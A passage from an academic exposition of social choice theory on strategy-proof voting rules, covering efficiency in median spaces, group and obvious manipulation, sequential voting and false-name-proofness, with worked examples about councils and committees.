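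In their 2005 paper, Barberà and colleagues dropped the assumption for groups that choose a set of objects. Voters may have any additive preference over all sets, including impossible ones, and vote for their best possible set. The results depend on how far the problem splits into independent parts. The paper divides the objects into the smallest groups, called sections, for which the possible choices within each group never depend on the choices outside it. For each section, there are three cases:

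- If only one combination of its objects is possible, there is nothing to decide.
- If exactly two combinations are possible, the section is a single yes-or-no question, and any winning coalitions will work as long as exactly one side always wins.
- If three or more combinations are possible, one voter decides the whole section.

This greatly changes the results for several of our examples:

| Problem | All ideals possible | Any additive preference |
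|---|---|---|
| Three policies without constraints | any quotas | any quotas |
| Defence requires foreign policy; the budget is independent | majority voting works on all three | one state decides defence and foreign policy; any quota for the budget |
| Build either a museum or both a pool and a library | majority voting works | majority voting works |
| Hire at least one of three applicants | quota rules | dictatorship |

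Even the one-way entailment, which is harmless when all ideals are feasible, now produces a dictator for two of the three policies. Majority voting can then be manipulated. Suppose a state values a joint defence policy at 3 and a joint foreign policy at −2. It would like defence alone, which is impossible, so it votes for both. Of the other four states, one wants both, one wants only foreign policy and two want neither. Foreign policy passes with three votes and defence fails with two, which is the worst result for the first state. If that state votes for neither, both proposals fail, and it is better off.

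The 2005 paper's second theorem allows all separable preferences, which leaves even fewer strategy-proof rules. With three or more outcomes, such a rule must be dictatorial unless the constraint only fixes some objects as always or never chosen and leaves the others independent. This is because a voter's ranking of the combinations within a section may now depend on decisions elsewhere. Suppose one state decides defence and foreign policy, while a joint budget needs unanimous support. The state would most like a joint defence policy and a joint budget without a joint foreign policy, but that is impossible. It may then prefer all three to the budget alone, but prefer none of them to defence and foreign policy without the budget. Its honest vote is for all three. If another state blocks the budget, the first state gets only defence and foreign policy, and would have done better by voting for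 neither.

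## Judging the rule before it is used

Strategy-proofness protects a group against a single voter who misreports preferences that lie in the domain. Before adopting a strategy-proof rule, the group should also check how good the rule's outcomes are, what voters could achieve by acting together, and what happens if some preferences do not fit the domain or if somebody votes twice.

### An outcome that everybody would trade

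Suppose a council of three decides by majority whether to build a pool, a library and a park. Each member wants two of the projects but cares most about stopping the third. The table shows each member's answers and how many points each answer is worth to her.

| | Pool | Library | Park | Value of building all three | Value of building nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes, 1 | yes, 1 | no, 3 | 2 | 3 |
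| Member 2 | yes, 1 | no, 3 | yes, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Member 3 | no, 3 | yes, 1 | yes, 1 | 2 | 3 |

Every project gets two votes, so the council builds all three, although every member would rather build nothing. The members' preferences are separable and nobody can gain by lying, but the rule is not efficient. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*, use the same pattern of ideals for a club that elects new members. They add that the example extends to any quota and to as few as two candidates. This claim is slightly too strong, because if an odd number of voters decide two yes-or-no questions by majority, the two majorities share a member, and the outcome is her ideal.

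The problem never arises on a line. An onto, strategy-proof rule picks a point between the lowest and highest peaks. For any proposed move away from that point, at least one voter has her peak at the point or on the opposite side, so she objects. The same argument works on a tree.

### When a strategy-proof rule is efficient

Nehring and Puppe determined exactly which strategy-proof rules on rich domains are efficient, and the answer depends on the dimension of the property space. Two properties are independent if some alternative has both, some has only the first, some has only the second, and some has neither. The dimension is the size of the largest set of properties in which every two are independent. The dimension is one for a fee or for a clinic site on a tree, two for a fee together with opening days, and three for the council's projects. A median space has dimension k or less exactly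 when it can be embedded in a product of k trees in a way that preserves betweenness.

Two more definitions are needed:

- A rule is weakly neutral if any two independent properties have the same winning coalitions. If "pool in" is independent of "library in", so is "pool out", so yes and no then need the same support. For an anonymous rule, this means a simple majority with an odd number of voters.
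- A rule is almost dictatorial if it has a local dictator who can also secure at least one of the two answers alone on every other issue.

The theorem states that a strategy-proof rule is efficient if and only if it is weakly neutral voting by issues and either the rule is almost dictatorial or the space is a median space of dimension at most two.

The council of nine that needs five votes to build a pool and seven to sell land shows why weak neutrality matters. Suppose six members want both and three want neither, so the pool passes and the sale fails. If the six care more about the sale than the pool, and the three care more about stopping the pool than stopping the sale, then all nine would prefer a sale without a pool to the pool without a sale that they got.

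With equal majorities and two dimensions, this cannot happen. If our five-member club takes the median for both the fee and the opening days, it charges 30 euros and opens six days a week. Suppose somebody proposes a higher fee and more days. At least three members want a fee of 30 or less, and at least three want six days or fewer, so some member belongs to both groups. The outcome lies between her peak and the proposal, so she prefers the outcome to the proposal. The same reasoning covers the other directions. Nehring and Puppe conclude that, with an odd number of voters and a product of two trees, majority voting on each issue is the only anonymous rule that is strategy-proof and efficient.

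In three dimensions, three majorities may have no voter in common. Every median space of dimension three or more contains a copy of the cube formed by the council's three projects, so the same inefficiency can occur there.

Outside median spaces, a voting rule can choose an outcome that everyone likes less than another available one. The ten-member committee that must hire at least one of A, B and C is an example. It hires every applicant who gets at least four votes, so if five members want only A and five want only B, it hires both. Suppose each member gives 3 points to rejecting her favourite's rival and 1 point to getting the answer she wants on each of the other two applicants. Then every member prefers hiring C alone, which gives her 3 points, to hiring A and B, which gives her 2.

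The possibilities for onto, strategy-proof rules on rich domains are:

| Dimension | Median spaces | Other spaces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All rules are efficient (a fee, a clinic on a tree) | All rules are almost dictatorial (unrestricted preferences) |
| 2 | Weakly neutral rules are efficient (a fee and opening days) | All rules give somebody a veto (two legal premises and a conclusion) |
| 3 or more | Only almost dictatorial rules can be efficient (three projects) | Anonymous rules may exist, but only almost dictatorial ones can be efficient (at least one of three applicants) |

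The court with two premises had only one anonymous rule, which accepts a proposition if all the judges do. If some judges accept only the first premise and the others only the second, the court rejects everything. Every judge could have single-peaked preferences and still prefer that the court accept everything.

For some location problems, a planner can tell from a map whether majority voting will be efficient. Nehring and Puppe consider a rectangular street grid with some crossings missing. If the remaining streets are connected and enclose no hole, as when a lake cuts into the town from its edge, the crossings form a median space of dimension at most two. An odd number of residents can then choose a site efficiently by majority voting, and the chosen crossing beats each of its neighbours in a pairwise vote. If the lake lies in the middle of the town, only almost dictatorial rules are efficient.

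### How serious the inefficiency is

All onto, strategy-proof rules on rich domains are at least weakly efficient, which Nehring and Puppe define to mean that the voters' peaks alone never show that everybody prefers some other alternative to the outcome. Let x be the outcome and y another alternative, and choose a property that x has and y lacks. That property won, so at least one voter's peak has it. Since y lacks a property that her peak and x share, y is not between them, and her peak does not show that she prefers y to x. So if any change needed every voter's consent, the ballots would give the group no clear reason to renegotiate.

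In a median space, an alternative that everybody prefers to the outcome also cannot be too close to it. Nehring and Puppe measure the distance between x and y by the largest number of mutually independent properties that x has and y lacks. No alternative at distance one from the outcome is ever better for everybody. This guarantee extends to distance two exactly when the rule is weakly neutral, and a rule that extends it to distance three is fully efficient. Majority voting on each issue is weakly neutral, so if a council decides ten yes-or-no questions this way, a package that all members prefer to the outcome must change at least three of the ten answers.

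With three voters and three questions, such cases are rare. If all combinations of separable orderings are equally likely, the probability that everybody prefers another outcome is 1 in 18,432. The voters' ideals form the required pattern with probability 3/32. Given that pattern, each voter independently prefers the opposite outcome with probability 1/12, so the probability that all of this happens is 3/32 × (1/12)³ = 1/18,432.

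An outcome that is some voter's peak is always efficient. With few questions, almost every combination of answers might be some voter's peak in a large electorate, but Nehring and Puppe point out that this fails when there are many questions. In 1990, voters in Los Angeles County decided 28 propositions on one ballot, and none of the roughly 1.8 million voters had voted for the winning combination. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker (1998) named this the paradox of multiple elections. It is less surprising given that 28 questions have about 268 million combinations of answers.

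The paradox does not prove that the voters chose badly, because an outcome that is nobody's ideal can still be efficient, as our club's fee of 30 euros and six opening days is. But when there are three or more independent questions and the outcome is nobody's ideal, the group can no longer rule out that everybody would prefer a different outcome.

### Voters who act together

A rule is group strategy-proof if no group of voters can jointly misreport and get an outcome that all its members prefer. For an onto rule, this implies efficiency, because the group may consist of all the voters. The council's majority rule is not group strategy-proof, because two members can exploit it. If members 1 and 2 vote against everything, each project gets at most one vote and the council builds nothing, which both members prefer to the outcome of truthful voting.

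Their agreement is fragile, however. Suppose member 3 votes honestly for the library and the park. The table gives the outcome and its value to member 1 and member 2, in that order:

| | Member 2 votes honestly | Member 2 votes against everything |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 votes honestly | all three projects: 2, 2 | only the library: 4, 0 |
| Member 1 votes against everything | only the park: 0, 4 | nothing: 3, 3 |

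The two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by breaking the agreement whether or not the other keeps it. Under any strategy-proof rule, honesty remains a best reply for each member of a conspiracy, so an agreement to lie is hard to enforce when the ballot is secret.

Efficiency does not rule out group manipulation. Suppose three residents decide by majority on two projects, a pool and a library. Resident 1 wants both, resident 2 only the pool and resident 3 only the library. The town builds both, which is resident 1's ideal and therefore efficient. If residents 2 and 3 each care more about stopping the project they dislike than about getting the one they want, they prefer building neither, and they can achieve this if each votes no on both projects.

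On a line, strategy-proofness also prevents manipulation by groups. Barberà and colleagues show that this holds more generally under a condition called sequential inclusion. For any two alternatives y and z, the condition concerns the voters who prefer y to z. Voter i comes before voter j if j prefers y to everything that i ranks no higher than z. For every y and z and every combination of voters' preferences, at least one of any two such voters must come before the other, and the relation must contain no cycles.

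The proof is short for a group of two. Suppose honest votes give z, a joint lie gives y, both members prefer y, and member 1 comes before member 2. If member 1 lies first, strategy-proofness means that she ranks the result, w, no higher than z. Since member 1 comes before him, member 2 prefers y to w. He can then get y by lying too, which contradicts strategy-proofness. The condition fails in the council's case because member 1 ranks "pool and park" below building everything, while it is member 2's favourite.

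Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2007), in *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*, found another sufficient condition. On the domains they call rich, which is a different notion from Nehring and Puppe's, strategy-proofness is equivalent to this requirement: if the outcome is x, and a voter changes her ordering so that x beats every attainable alternative that was no better than x before, the outcome remains x. The same holds when several voters change their orderings in this way, because we can apply the requirement to each of them in turn. Le Breton and Zaporozhets use the result to give a new proof of a slightly weaker version of Zhou's 1991 impossibility theorem on dividing a budget among public goods.

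A group that wants to manipulate usually has to guess how everyone else will vote. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, therefore study lies that look profitable without such knowledge. The members of a group know which outcomes each joint report leaves possible, but not what outsiders will report. A lie is obvious in either of two cases:

- Honesty could lead to an outcome that all members rank below everything the lie could lead to.
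- The lie could lead to an outcome that all members rank above everything honesty could lead to.

The results on obvious manipulation by groups allow all preferences, so they show how a rule performs when the domain restriction fails. With three or more alternatives, dictatorships are the only onto, peaks-only rules that never give any group an obvious manipulation. Now suppose a rule may use more than the peaks but must elect any alternative that more than half the voters rank first. With at least three voters and at least three alternatives, every such rule gives some group an obvious manipulation, except possibly when there are exactly four voters and three alternatives, where the Borda count is immune.

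Rules still differ in how large a group must be to have an obvious manipulation. When voters choose a set of objects by quotas, the smallest such group is the smallest one that can decide the outcome for some object by itself. In the earlier example of the council of nine, the pool needs five votes and the sale needs seven. Suppose three members most want both and most fear a sale without a pool. If they vote honestly, they may get that worst outcome, because the other six may support only the sale. If all three vote against the sale, it gets at most six votes and fails.

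If an object needs q of n votes, blocking it takes n − q + 1 voters. The smaller of these two numbers is largest at a simple majority. With nine voters and a quota of five, no group of up to four has an obvious manipulation. With a quota of seven, this holds only for groups of one or two, and under unanimity even a single voter may have one. On a line, the ordinary median protects our five-member club against obvious manipulation by pairs. With evenly spaced phantoms, or with all four phantoms at 50, even a single member can have an obvious manipulation if her preferences need not be single-peaked.

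### Voters whose preferences do not fit

Wrong assumptions about preferences also matter when everybody acts alone. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, imagine a university department that could hire two outstanding professors, Borda and Condorcet. A committee member would love to have either of them but expects chaos if both come. Let her ranking be

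Borda ≻ Condorcet ≻ nobody ≻ both.

Suppose the committee has three members, and a candidate needs two votes to be hired. The second member wants both candidates, and the third wants only Condorcet. If the first member votes for Borda, her favourite, the department hires both, which is her worst outcome. She does better by voting for nobody, because the department then hires only Condorcet.

With quotas above one vote and below unanimity, a voter with any non-separable ordering can sometimes gain by misreporting. For some object x and some set S without x, either her ideal set includes x but she prefers S to S with x added, or her ideal set excludes x but she prefers S with x added. The other voters' reports can settle every other object as in S, whatever she does, and leave the decision on x to her. An honest vote then gives her the worse of the two sets. The separable domain is therefore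 maximal for these rules, since they are no longer strategy-proof if even one ordering is added.

Under extreme quotas, somewhat more preferences give a voter no reason to lie. If one vote is enough to hire each candidate, a member whose ideal is to hire both always gets it, even though her second choice may be to hire nobody, which separability would forbid. Majority voting therefore looks bad when rules are compared by which preferences can ever give a voter a reason to lie. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* reports that all quotas between the two extremes tie for worst by this criterion.

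The paper instead proposes asking how much a voter must know before she can lie without risk. Given the ballots she knows, a lie is safe if it makes her better off for some combinations of the unknown ballots and worse off for none. Suppose a member of the council of nine most wants both a pool and the land sale, but prefers neither to a pool alone. The sale needs seven votes, so once she knows that three members oppose it, she knows it cannot pass and can safely vote against the pool. She would need to know of only one opponent if the sale required unanimity, and of five if it required a majority.

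In general, the smallest number of ballots that can make a safe lie possible is the smaller of q and n − q + 1, for the object where this number is lowest. It is thus the same as the size of the smallest group with an obvious manipulation. With an odd number of voters, a simple majority on every object is again the best quota rule, and the ordinary median is the best of Moulin's anonymous, onto rules. No rule can do better if it

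- depends only on peaks and treats voters alike,
- respects unanimous first choices, and
- keeps the winner when a voter switches her support to it.

For any such rule, knowing about half of the voters' ballots can make a safe lie possible.

Counting opportunities to manipulate can lead to the opposite recommendation. One rule keeps a fixed status quo unless all voters name the same alternative. With strict preferences and more voters than alternatives, it has the fewest manipulable combinations of preferences among anonymous, onto rules that depend only on peaks. But a voter who learns just one other ballot may be able to lie safely. If that ballot names a compromise she prefers to the status quo, her own favourite cannot win, so she loses nothing by naming the compromise too.

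### Deciding one question after another

If voters' opinions on one question depend on the answer to another, a group may want to vote in sequence and announce each result before the next vote. Suppose three members have these preferences:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | only the pool | only the library | neither | both |
| Member 2 | only the library | only the pool | neither | both |
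| Member 3 | both | only the pool | only the library | neither |

If the three members vote on both projects at once and each votes for their ideal outcome, each project gets two votes. The town builds both, which is the worst outcome for two of the members. If they vote on the pool first, it passes, and members 1 and 2 then reject the library. The town builds only the pool, which is the best outcome for member 1 and the second best for the others.

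But members can still gain by voting dishonestly when the issues are decided in sequence. Suppose the library comes first. If each member votes according to her own ideal, the library passes and the pool then fails. Member 3 wants the library, but she prefers the pool alone to the library alone. She can get the pool alone by voting against the library, because all three members will then support the pool. Whoever sets the order also influences the outcome if voters do not look ahead.

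Even if everybody looks ahead perfectly, voting in sequence can harm all of them. Suppose three members vote on projects A, B and C in that order, and everybody ranks building two or more projects last:

- Member 1: only C ≻ nothing ≻ only A ≻ only B
- Member 2: only B ≻ only C ≻ nothing ≻ only A
- Member 3: nothing ≻ only A ≻ only B ≻ only C

If the members reject A and B, members 1 and 2 will pass C. The vote on B is therefore a choice between B and C, and members 2 and 3 prefer B. So the first vote is a choice between A and B. Members 1 and 3 prefer A, so the group builds A alone, even though everyone would rather build nothing. If the members had voted on all three projects at once and supported their ideals, no project would have received more than one vote, and they would have built nothing.

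The group can instead combine dependent questions into one, as with the swimming hall and the tax, but a single voter may then have to decide it.

### Voters with several identities

In an online vote, one person may open several accounts. Bonifacio and Fioravanti call a rule false-name-proof if no voter can gain by submitting copies of her ballot under other names. They combine this with participation, which requires that no voter does better by abstaining.

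Suppose a voter submits a second copy of her ballot. By false-name-proofness, the new outcome is no better for her. By participation, applied as if the copy came from another voter with the same preferences, it is no worse. Since nobody is indifferent between different outcomes, the outcome stays the same. A rule that satisfies both conditions can therefore depend only on which ballots appear, not on how often each appears, so it must be anonymous and cannot be majority voting.

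For groups that choose a set of objects, Bonifacio and Fioravanti also require that every set be a possible outcome, that the rule depend only on voters' peaks, and that all objects count alike. No rule meets all five requirements if voters may have any preferences over sets, but some rules do if preferences are separable. One such rule selects every object that gets at least one vote, and another selects only the objects that every voter votes for.

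A third rule counts each distinct ballot once and chooses the objects that appear on more than half of them. This rule is not strategy-proof, even with separable preferences. Suppose two voters want only x and a third wants nothing. Only one of the two distinct ballots contains x, so x is not chosen. If one supporter of x adds y to her ballot, there are three distinct ballots. Two contain x and one contains y, so the rule chooses only x, as she wanted. Fioravanti and Massó (2024) showed that on the separable domain, an onto rule that is both strategy-proof and false-name-proof must choose each object either whenever at least one voter supports it or only when all voters do.

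Separability is needed here too. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that if even one non-separable ordering is possible, some rule that previously met all five requirements gives a voter with that ordering a reason to abstain. Suppose one committee member votes for Borda and another for both candidates. Under the rule that counts distinct ballots, the department hires only Borda. A third member wants only Condorcet but thinks that hiring both would be worst. If she votes for Condorcet, each candidate appears on two of the three ballots and the department hires both, so she does better by abstaining.

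The group therefore has to choose which kinds of manipulation its quotas guard against. A simple majority gives the best protection against manipulation by groups of voters and by voters who know other people's ballots, but anyone with enough accounts can overturn its result. The quotas that make extra accounts useless let a single voter secure or block a project, and if her preferences are not separable, she may need to know only one other ballot to lie safely.
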